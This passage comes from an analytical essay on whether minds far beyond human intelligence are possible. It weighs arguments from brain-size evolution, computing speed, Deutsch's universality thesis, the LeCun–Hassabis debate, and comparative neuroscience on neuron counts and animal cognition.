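The argument only requires that larger brains have drawbacks. Natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the drawbacks of more tissue reduce the number of surviving children as much as its benefits increase it. So the fact that our brains stopped growing does not show that more brain would have been useless. The last bit of tissue added was probably still useful, since otherwise people with smaller brains would have had more surviving children.

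But this reasoning cannot show how much a larger brain would have added, and the benefit might have been shrinking fast. The reproductive benefit of a larger brain is also hard to translate into a gain in intellectual ability. Extra talent for physics would not have helped a hunter-gatherer raise more children, so evolution may have left large gains of that kind unexplored. Showing that our limits came from hips and food supplies removes one reason to expect a ceiling near the human level, but it doesn't give a reason to expect large gains above it. The argument depends on premise 2 for that.

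Speed gives the largest numbers. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Taking one billion, the ratio is ten million to one. The supplement then allows a thousand transistor operations, one after another, for every neural spike:

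$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{switches per second}}{10^{3}\ \text{switches per spike}\ \times\ 10^{2}\ \text{spikes per second}} = 10^{4}$$

That would be human-style thought at 10,000 times human speed. The supplement acknowledges that the estimate leaves things out, chiefly the work a neuron does in "deciding" whether to fire, for which scientists have no agreed figure. Real computers also spend much of their time moving data. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, a machine would still do a century's thinking in a year. The main limitation is that the calculation assumes someone has the right program to run, so it shows only how fast a mind could go once somebody knew how to build it.

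Slow signals also limit how large a brain can usefully be. *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) gives 75 metres a second as the top speed of signals along nerve fibres, about four million times slower than signals could travel in a machine. A nerve signal would take 1.3 seconds to cross a brain 100 metres wide, while an electronic signal would cover the same distance in less than a millionth of a second. The parts of a brain as large as an office building would therefore coordinate badly, whereas a computer of that size works well.

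The exception is energy efficiency, where MIRI concedes that computers currently use far more energy than brains for the same work. But their owners can buy more energy, whereas our ancestors had to forage for theirs. A data centre drawing 100 million watts uses as much power as five million brains.

### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve:

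- An AI can take in and put out information very fast. Present language models can read several books in seconds.
- More compute can speed up its internal processing, either by running each line of thought faster or by following more of them in parallel.
- Its working memory and long-term memory can be far larger than ours.
- It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.
- Its owners can copy it exactly, together with everything it has learned, and can pause, restore or restart the copies as needed.
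- Copies can share their experiences directly. If they are alike enough, they can even share the raw adjustments that learning makes to their parameters.

Most of these would make AIs faster or more numerous, which is not the same as making them qualitatively smarter. Working memory is the clearest exception, as in the example of the lamp with many switches. Shared experience might be another. A doctor who remembered every patient a million colleagues had treated could notice diseases that no doctor could notice in one ordinary career.

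Genewein and colleagues note, however, that watching someone else act can be a poor way to learn what causes what. If doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients, the records may make the drug look deadly. An AI that could run its own trial would soon correct this mistake, but it might not if it had only the records.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Neil Lawrence. He argues that because people think a great deal but communicate very slowly, this bottleneck forces us to build deep, compressed models of the world and of each other. A machine that can take in everything at once may never need such models and so may never develop them. If he is right, one of the limits in premise 1 is partly responsible for our intelligence, and removing it would have drawbacks as well as benefits. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems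 to give AI systems many of our abstractions ready-made, but they don't know whether this is enough.

### The case that machines cannot get there at all

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think building smarter-than-human intelligence is impossible. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates a thesis they first published as a book in 2022. They are strict materialists and accept that intelligence is physical. But they argue that a computer can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can adequately model a complex system like a human being. By a complex system they mean one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. In their view, mathematics captures such systems only in part, so no program can reproduce what those systems do.

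The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process $X(t)$ is ergodic if its average over a long enough time $T$ equals $E[X]$, its average over all the ways it could have gone:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of failure from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everybody starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents, because a lucky few hold nearly all the money.

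Training a learning system makes its average error small on a set of examples, and developers hope that the error will also be small on new cases. The mathematics guarantees this only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their circumstances keep changing.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a system that learns from the past has no guarantee of coping with the future, but it doesn't follow that the system will fail. People have no guarantee either, since everything they know about the future also comes from the past, their own or their ancestors'. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to a changing world "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But evolution and childhood have prepared the brain over a very long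 time. If one physical system can learn to cope with a changing world, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain what prevents any machine from doing so. The missing guarantee can't be the explanation, because people lack it too.

Their answer is that we could never obtain the right model. They point out that simulating a brain from basic physics would require knowing the state of about $10^{26}$ particles and their surroundings. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that computability in principle settles what engineers can do. It is much weaker against Chalmers, whose emulation needs only to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and weaker still against his other argument, from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a model of it. Similarly, developers who train a neural network specify a learning process and do not write down equations for the mind that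 results. One could reply that evolution had enormous amounts of time and luck, but that would show only that intelligence is hard to build, not that building it is impossible.

Requiring a complete model is also too strict. Meteorologists forecast tomorrow's rain without tracking every molecule of air. Similarly, an AI would not have to reproduce any human being in full to plan, invent and persuade better than we do.

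Existing theory covers changing worlds. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, is optimal on average over all computable environments, including ones that are not ergodic. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't prevent a general theory of intelligent action. However, no computer can run AIXI, so the theory doesn't give engineers a program they can use.

Landgrebe and Smith also criticize the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. They cite OpenAI's audit of a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The audit found signs that models had seen some solutions in training, and it found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had not solved reliably. Both problems make the scores harder to trust, though leaked solutions raise them and tests that reject correct solutions lower them. But Landgrebe and Smith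 say that bad benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Recent mathematics counts against it. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of machine-written manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they always expected computers to do well in rule-governed domains like mathematics. A fairer test would be months of work among people whose aims keep changing. If a machine did this reliably, very little would remain to support their thesis.

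Landgrebe and Smith's argument about machines does not apply to biological minds, so someone could accept it and still think that a mind well beyond ours is possible. Chalmers suggests that people might enhance brains through genetics, drugs or surgery, though he expects a biological core to limit how far this can go.

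## Whether human minds can already understand everything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person can come to understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a machine could think faster or remember more than we do, but it could not surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees.

Deutsch agrees that thinking is physical, that machines could do it, and that they could have far more speed and memory than a brain. But he denies that any amount of speed and memory would produce a higher kind of mind.

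### From universal computers to universal explainers

The idea comes from the theory of computation. An ordinary Turing machine has one fixed table of rules, so a machine built for adding can only add. In 1936 Turing described a machine that reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates that machine step by step. To make this universal machine do something new, you change only what is on the tape. A laptop works the same way, which is why you can run a new program without rebuilding it.

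Simpler machines are not universal. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether the brackets in a formula match. The formula could start with anywhere from zero to ten opening brackets, which is eleven possible counts, so at least two counts must leave the automaton in the same state. It can't distinguish those two, so it will get some formulas wrong. A Turing machine avoids this by keeping a tally on its tape.

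Turing machines can compute things that finite automata cannot, but there is no similar step above the Turing machine. Extra tapes or quantum hardware may make it faster, but they don't let it compute anything new. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies this to AI in *The Singularity Is Far*. He doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, because it would have been just as reasonable, and wrong, to expect machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. He thinks we could follow the history that such AIs made, though perhaps only in extreme slow motion. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Aaronson on Singularity*, agreed that AIs would be comprehensible.

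Deutsch makes the full argument in a 2019 essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, and in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. It has five steps:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. The human brain can carry out a universal set of elementary operations, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that any computer can run.
3. The only hardware limits on human thought are therefore speed and memory.
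4. Technology can raise both to the level of any other mind, because people can use the same devices.
5. All thinking beings create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses.

If all five hold, humans and AGIs can understand exactly the same things.

Deutsch also considers the possibility that some thoughts need special hardware. According to him, the astronomer Martin Rees believes that aliens might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we could not, much as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies with the example of someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part interacts with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and doses could replace it and let the person feel love. He argues that the same would be true of a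 missing organ of mathematical insight.

### What apes share with us

The hardware half of this argument is sound, but it applies to apes as well as people. Deutsch accepts this, and told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could in principle give it a fully human intellect, although he considers the hardware deficient. So by his account, a chimpanzee fails to understand geometry mainly because it lacks the right program.

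Minds could still differ in the programs they run. A laptop can run any chess program, but it will not play chess if it has only a calculator installed. Similarly, a brain's ability to run any program does not show that the program it does run is as good as any other. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that all thinkers create knowledge in the same way. Deutsch takes this claim from the philosopher Karl Popper, and no theorem about computers supports it.

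Even if human minds can already understand everything, minds could still differ enormously in skill. Two chemists may both work by guessing and testing, and one may need three guesses where the other needs three million. Aaronson (2022) illustrates such a difference in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. He wanted an example of superintelligence that assumed nothing doubtful, so he imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thousands of sped-up copies of other great minds were added, people would have little left to do except understand and carry out the AIs' ideas. Aaronson thought the AIs would far outperform us, and that their advantage would be not exactly like ours over chimpanzees, "but not exactly unlike it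 either".

The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that searching a thousand times faster hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so success depends on searching in the right place. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for shortcuts. That seems right as a defence of his example, but Pinker's argument also gives good reason to doubt Deutsch, even though Pinker himself thinks general intelligence is a meaningless concept. If science depends on the quality of the guesses, a mind that guessed better than any human could have a lead that we couldn't close just by thinking faster.

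Deutsch could reply that people would install whatever program made the better guesses. They might, but they would then have different minds. The same is true of the extra memory and speed in his fourth step. If people need new hardware before they can understand something, then the upgraded person is smarter than present humans, so minds above the present human level are possible. The upgrade shows at most that people need not be left behind. Even that depends on the upgrades arriving in time, and Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.

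Deutsch points out that technology has assisted thought since people invented writing and tallying. But a notebook only stores information. To see how two pages are connected, the reader still has to hold both in working memory, which fits only a handful of items.

### A calculation with pencil and paper

Some arithmetic shows how slow the slow motion could be. Take a language model with 100 billion parameters. To produce one fragment of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter:

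$$2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{operations} \div 1\ \text{per second} = 2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 6{,}300\ \text{years}.$$

A person doing a language model's calculations by hand, at one operation a second without rest, would take about 6,000 years to produce one fragment of text. An answer of 1,000 words, or about 1,300 fragments, would take about eight million years. Printed at 500 to a page, the model's parameters would fill 200 million pages.

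If eight billion people shared the work perfectly and made no mistakes, the calculation would go much faster, taking 25 seconds per fragment and about nine hours for the whole answer. None of them would know what the answer meant until they read it, and even then they would not know why the model had given that answer rather than another. Universality in Turing's sense guarantees only that people can carry out the computation, but Deutsch's argument also requires that they can understand it.

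The calculation doesn't refute him, because an explanation can be vastly shorter than the computation behind it. A weather model does trillions of operations, but "cold air is moving in from the north" may be all anyone needs to know. The important question is whether everything worth knowing has an explanation short enough for a person to understand. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that some decisions of an intelligent system will have no such explanation. Anyone can in principle rewrite a neural network as a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. This is a fair point about completely accurate explanations, but the paper sets a very high standard by requiring them. People can't give a completely accurate account of how they recognise a friend's face, and we manage with rough accounts of one another.

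The paper also predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has tested that high. But IQ doesn't measure how difficult a concept is. The suggestion that limited memory and attention put some concepts out of reach is more reasonable, and it doesn't depend on an IQ threshold.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, while a brain has a limited number of distinguishable states, like a very large finite automaton. There is no most capable finite automaton, because adding states always makes more tasks possible. For example, an automaton with a hundred states can keep track of more open brackets than one with ten. People can extend their memory by writing things down, but to match a universal machine they would need unlimited paper and time, which nobody has.

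Running out of time can also make a difficulty permanent. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve a problem in order to keep the conditions in which they can solve problems at all. If a civilisation needs fifty years to find a defence against a disease that will destroy it in five, it will never find the defence. A mind that found it in a month would have done something the civilisation could never do, even though humans could understand every step.

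### What humanity could never do

People who discuss AI on internet forums often make the universality argument without any theory of computation. They point out that humans build rockets, fly aeroplanes and talk to one another across oceans, and that chimpanzees could never do any of this, however long they had. They then ask what useful thing a superintelligence could do that humanity could not do before the end of the universe. If nobody can name one, they argue, the gap between humans and a superintelligence must be of a different and smaller kind than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Vinding's claim that a lineage can make the human leap only once would support the same conclusion.

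A chimpanzee couldn't have named a rocket either. We should expect to be bad at listing the achievements of minds above ours, whether or not such minds are possible, so an empty list is only weak evidence against them. But humans are better placed than chimpanzees to make the list, because we can describe goals that we have no idea how to reach. People described flying to the Moon many centuries before anyone could do it. We can write down today's unsolved problems in mathematics and medicine, and we make slow progress on many of them, while chimpanzees make no progress on rockets. This is the best part of the forum argument, and it suggests that our position differs from that of chimpanzees.

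However, being able to state a problem doesn't guarantee that we can solve it, and past progress is mainly evidence about similar problems. Hard problems may be like the lamp with many switches, where no pattern appears until one mind considers every switch. If a drug's effect depended on two hundred genes in this way, splitting the genes among geneticists wouldn't help. It is an open question whether important problems of this kind exist.

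The challenge also depends on what counts as humanity. If humanity includes the machines people build, the claim is true but uninformative, since one of those machines could be a superintelligence. If it excludes them, giving humans until the end of the universe amounts to asking what they could *never* do. Under that earlier reading of "qualitatively smarter", almost nothing ranks above anything else.

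Deutsch thinks that our prehistoric ancestors were already capable of creative thought, but that cultures which punished novelty kept them in near stasis for hundreds of thousands of years. If so, universality gives little comfort, because two groups can have the same capacity to understand everything while one has stone tools and the other has nuclear weapons. Deutsch also says AGIs could be very dangerous, exactly as humans are, and he expects safety to come from giving them full rights and raising them as members of an open society.

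### Concepts that may be closed to us

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn hold that human minds probably can't grasp some concepts, however much time they have. Fodor argued in the 1980s that any mind with a definite structure will be better at forming some ideas than others, and that there may well be thoughts it can't have. McGinn pointed out that rats can't grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys can't grasp some things that we can. Since our brains are also products of evolution, he argued, it would be odd if they had no such limits.

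McGinn's main example is how a brain produces consciousness. We can study consciousness by introspection, which doesn't reveal neurons, and the brain with our senses and instruments, which detect things arranged in space but never an experience. He concludes that we may be unable to form a concept of what connects the two by either method. The connection would still be natural, and a differently built mind might find it easy to understand.

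Deutsch told Patel that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why. Otherwise the same reasoning could support any claim. One could say that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier, and no experiment short of examining him would refute it. Deutsch contrasts this with mathematics, where some propositions have been proved undecidable, but he does not think even that limits understanding. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write the function down and study its properties, though they would lose some ability to predict.

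He is right to ask for an explanation. McGinn offers one for consciousness, but it is not very convincing, because science often discovers things, such as electrons, that neither the senses nor introspection reveal. We also can't tell from a long failure alone whether a problem is beyond us or merely hard. Many nineteenth-century biologists thought that living things needed a special vital force, but later chemical explanations of life did not require one.

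The comparison with other species is a stronger argument that human understanding has limits. Every other animal we know of has limits that it could not discover for itself, so the claim that humans are the only exception needs a good argument. Deutsch argues that explanation is a different kind of ability, which other animals lack entirely. That may be true, but we know of only one species that can explain things, and we have no independent way to check that it can explain everything. If Fodor and McGinn are right, minds of a higher kind than ours are possible in the strictest sense. But the extra concepts such minds had might not be useful in a conflict, and adding compute to the systems we have might not be enough to reach them.

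### Why some people do not learn

Universality should apply to people as well as to civilisations, and Patel pressed Deutsch on this. A national literacy survey placed between 21 and 24% of Americans at its lowest level, which meant they could not do things like total a bank deposit slip or find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, let alone invent it.

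Deutsch answered that people who can't read a driving licence could learn to explain quantum computing. Some people have brain damage that prevents this, but he thinks a quarter of the population can't have such damage, so the cause must be software. He compared them with the writer Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a country whose language they had never wanted to speak, and they soon spoke it. On this view, someone who can't read a driving licence is living in a different culture and would have to learn much of ours before quantum computing made sense.

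Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, which is about what you would get by testing one person on two different days. If intelligence were a matter of culture and choice, different homes should produce much larger differences in IQ. Deutsch suggested that adults might respond unconsciously to some feature of a child's appearance, and that this treatment, perhaps between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, might determine IQ. Identical twins look alike, so they would get the same treatment in any home.

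This explanation could be true, but nobody has identified the feature or the treatment, and Patel was right to find it strange that researchers had missed something that adoptive parents in different countries reliably respond to. The explanation also makes the theory very hard to test, because whenever a person fails to learn something, Deutsch can say that they did not want to learn it enough or started with the wrong ideas. A partly genetic difference in ability is the simpler explanation.

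That wouldn't refute universality by itself. Someone who learns at a tenth of the usual speed might eventually understand the same things, and Deutsch allows that people may be born with some of their software. But if he is right that software separates a person who invents quantum computing from one who can't add up a deposit slip, then software matters enormously, and there is no reason to think that some human already has the best version.

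### Whether humans are general at all

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, disputes the idea that human intelligence is universal. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that humans seem general only to themselves, The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. As an example, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

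Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that a general one can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. Hassabis found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747, even if Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess.

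LeCun and his co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They attribute the objection that brains are "extremely general" to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had backed him. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and they say it would make little difference if they were, because finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

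The sliver is certainly tiny. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are $2^{1024}$ different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, or about $10^{308}$. But nearly all of these are patternless, like most of the problems in the no-free-lunch theorem, so being unable to learn them matters little. Chess is better evidence, because it has plenty of structure and people have studied it for centuries, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than we can. Some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which supports Hassabis's view of what people can learn, but they are still far worse at it than those animals, which supports LeCun's view of how well people can learn it.

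Much of the disagreement is about whether to count limits on time and memory. Hassabis sets them aside when he calls brains general, while LeCun insists on including them. On Hassabis's view, a smarter mind could learn only what we could also learn in principle, but it would need less data and less time. His argument doesn't limit how far ahead of us it could get.

LeCun's view leaves more room for machines to surpass us, since humans can do only a small part of what is useful. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI research should aim for a system that could learn to beat people at anything they can do, and to do useful things they can't. They expect it to consist of specialists, because a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do each task less well than a system that does only that task. People who had to compete with these specialists would be little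 better off than if they faced a single system with the same abilities. LeCun instead bases his reassurance about AI on the claim that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate.

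## Brain size and ability across species and among people

People have much larger brains than chimpanzees and can do far more. This comparison is the main biological support for premise 2 of the default argument, the claim that more cognitive resources have brought large differences in ability. But people and chimpanzees also differ in upbringing, anatomy and brain wiring, so comparing these two species alone can't show that brain size caused the difference in ability.

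### Counting neurons

Textbooks long said that the human brain contains 100 billion neurons, the cells that process and pass on signals. When the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked senior colleagues about this figure, most thought that somebody had established it, but none could name the original source (*The Human Brain in Numbers*, 2009).

Her own method counts cells by turning brain tissue into soup. *All brains are made of this* explains that the researchers break up the tissue in a detergent that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, dye a sample, count the nuclei under a microscope and scale up to the full volume. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes how they find out how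 many of the cells are neurons, using a marker for a protein that nearly all neurons have in their nuclei.

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) applied this method to the brains of adult men and found an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the true number of neurons could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion is about twice the number a gorilla has.

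Neuron counts matter because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. If $M$ is the mass of the brain and $N$ the number of neurons, Herculano-Houzel's data give

$$M \propto N^{1.55}\ \text{for rodents}, \qquad M \propto N^{1.06}\ \text{for primates}.$$

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. The capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, and a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms, about four times as much as a blue whale's.

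By the primate rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain should have 93 billion neurons, which is close to the 86 billion that people have. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only larger. The match is worse for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons there, and people have 16 billion. She calls this slightly below expectations, though the shortfall is about a third. These figures don't support the view that humans have unusually many cortical neurons for the size of their brains.

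Herculano-Houzel also estimates that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. If ability simply tracked the number of neurons, gorillas should be about as far ahead of baboons as we are ahead of gorillas, but they don't seem to be. She suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability might grow exponentially with their number, or jump when the number passes some threshold. Either would support the default argument, but nobody has measured such a curve. Some other human advantage over gorillas could also explain these facts.

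### Tests across species

Testing whether brain size predicts ability requires a fair way to compare ability across species. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, Deaner and colleagues (2006) pooled results from nine types of primate experiment. No group of primates did especially well on particular types of test, but some groups did better overall, with the great apes doing best. The team then compared these results with eight measures of brain size and reported in *Bigger is smarter* (2007) that overall brain size was the best predictor and that correcting for body size may have been a mistake.

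The usual way to correct for body size is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest EQ of any mammal, between 7 and 8. But Herculano-Houzel notes that capuchin monkeys do worse than gorillas on cognitive tests despite having a much higher EQ.

Some correction for body size is probably necessary, since a large body has more muscle to control and more skin to monitor, as Deaner told his employer, Grand Valley State University. *A farewell to EQ* (2021) estimates the correction by comparing males and females in species where one sex is much larger. It suggests that brain size must rise in proportion to body mass to the power of 0.27 for ability to stay the same. An animal ten times as heavy would then need a brain about 1.9 times as large to be equally clever.

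*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) reports experiments on 567 animals from 36 species, using two tasks. In one, an animal gets used to finding food in one place, then watches somebody move it to another. It passes if it searches the new place. In the other, the animal learns to take food from the end of an opaque cylinder and then gets a transparent one. It passes if it still goes round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the side. Across species, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, well ahead of brain volume corrected for body size.

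The sample is impressive, but both tasks test whether an animal can hold back an obvious response, which is a small part of intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the data but argues that we can't learn much from them about how self-control evolved. The pattern also may not hold across all animal groups. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reports that, on the moved-food task, brain size predicted scores among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. Only monkeys and apes did clearly better than chance. However, the comparison included only three bird species and six species of prosimian (lemurs and their relatives), so it could easily have missed a real ability in either group.

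A more basic problem with all such comparisons is that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, as *Whatever you want* points out. Primates with big brains are nearly always big animals, which also tend to live longer and grow up more slowly, so any of these traits could be partly responsible for their scores.

Breeding experiments avoid this problem. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) examined guppies descended from parents chosen for large or small brains. Relative to body size, the brains in the two lines differed by more than 15%, and their neuron counts differed correspondingly. Earlier experiments had found cognitive differences between the lines. This is better evidence than a correlation because the breeders changed brain size deliberately, though the change was small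 and guppies have very small brains.

### Elephants, whales and crows

An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.2 kilograms, nearly three times as much as ours. In 2009, before anyone had counted its neurons, Herculano-Houzel calculated that it would have 241 billion if it followed the primate rule and 23 billion if it followed the rodent rule, and she thought the lower figure more likely. Her group later counted 257 billion. About 98% of these were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. So the total number of neurons is a poor guide to ability across very different animals, though the number in the cortex might still be a good one.

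Whales are also a problem for the idea that the number of neurons in the cortex explains differences in intelligence between species. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion of these neurons, more than twice as many as a person. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* suggests a possible reply, which is that whales and elephants use more of their brains to run their enormous bodies. This may be true, but a theory predicts very little if we change the measure whenever an animal doesn't fit. We also don't know how intelligent whales are, since they have no hands and it is hard to give them the tests we give apes.

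Birds also complicate the link between brain size and ability, because some do well with very small brains. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, yet *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds matched the apes at the transparent-cylinder task, a test of self-control. Parrots, too, are among the animals with the most self-control. The task is fairly easy, so animals that all do well on it might still differ on a harder one, but the result shows that a well-designed brain can do a lot with very little tissue. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that the birds with larger brains did better than the other birds. Size seems to matter among brains of a similar type, but a crow's brain achieves much more per gram than an ape's.

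### More capacity or a different design

A difference in degree can produce a difference in kind, as in the earlier example of a lamp with many switches. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that human minds came about this way. They define information capacity as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time, and they think a general increase in it is enough to explain language, tool-making, reasoning about other minds and everything else that seems special about us.

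Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABAB. An animal that can hold only three items in mind can't find the repetition. They think that many rules in grammar and analogy have this form, and that children begin to grasp these rules between the ages of three and five, when they can first relate four things at once.

They also point to large differences on tasks that don't seem to require any special human talent. In one, the subject has to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. To reach 90% accuracy, monkeys needed 3,508 attempts, chimpanzees 2,208 and children aged three to five 203. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In another project, researchers raised a child and a bonobo with similar language training. Over nine months, the average length of the child's utterances rose from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

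The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. In their view, other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but only humans can reason about relations between things that look nothing alike. For example, we can recognize that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, even though the two pairs look very different.

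The evidence on whether other animals can compare relations is mixed. Chimpanzees usually fail when they have to match one relation to another, but they can succeed after learning a token that stands for "same". Cantlon and Piantadosi take this to mean that symbols reduce the load on memory and that chimpanzees already had the underlying ability. A sceptic can object that the token changes the task, because a chimpanzee can now match one token to another without comparing any relations. This objection is weaker for crows, which have passed simple versions of the test without tokens.

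Cantlon and Piantadosi make a good case that many supposed gaps between humans and other animals are gradual. Their explanation, that humans have greater information capacity, is hard to test because, as they admit, capacity is difficult to measure directly. If we instead infer a species' capacity from how well it learns, we can't then use capacity to explain why it learns well. The children in these experiments had also spent years learning from other people. The proposed biological cause, a denser cortex, fits badly with Herculano-Houzel's figures. By her primate rule, a brain like ours should have nearly 18 million neurons per gram of cortex, but we have about 13 million. We have more neurons than other primates because our brains are bigger.

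Who is right matters a great deal for premise 2. If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, human intelligence required a new kind of mechanism, and enlarging a chimpanzee's brain would only have produced a smarter chimpanzee. Minds far beyond ours might then require someone to discover another new mechanism.

### Brain volume and test scores among people

Among people, brain size and intelligence are related, but only weakly. A correlation is 0 if two quantities are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues pooled studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reviews later estimates. A re-analysis of only healthy adults gave 0.31, and only the studies with better tests gave 0.39. Among 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a large medical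 database, the correlation was 0.276. In 2019, Gideon Nave and his colleagues found 0.19 in a slightly smaller sample from the same database. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) again found a positive relation, this time among more than 26,000 people.

A correlation of 0.276 means that brain volume accounts for less than 8% of the variation in scores. The relation may not be causal, since good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem. Early sibling studies found no relation, but they were small. In 2019, James Lee and his colleagues found a correlation of about 0.18 among siblings in a much larger sample, which suggests that brain size has some effect. Something must offset that effect between the sexes, since men have larger brains than women on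 average but about the same average IQ.

The correlation between brain size and ability depends on how much brain size varies, so these low numbers don't show that a much larger brain would be hardly any better. If the rules of a race kept every engine within 10% of the same size, engine size would barely predict who won, but a car with an engine ten times larger would still perform very differently.

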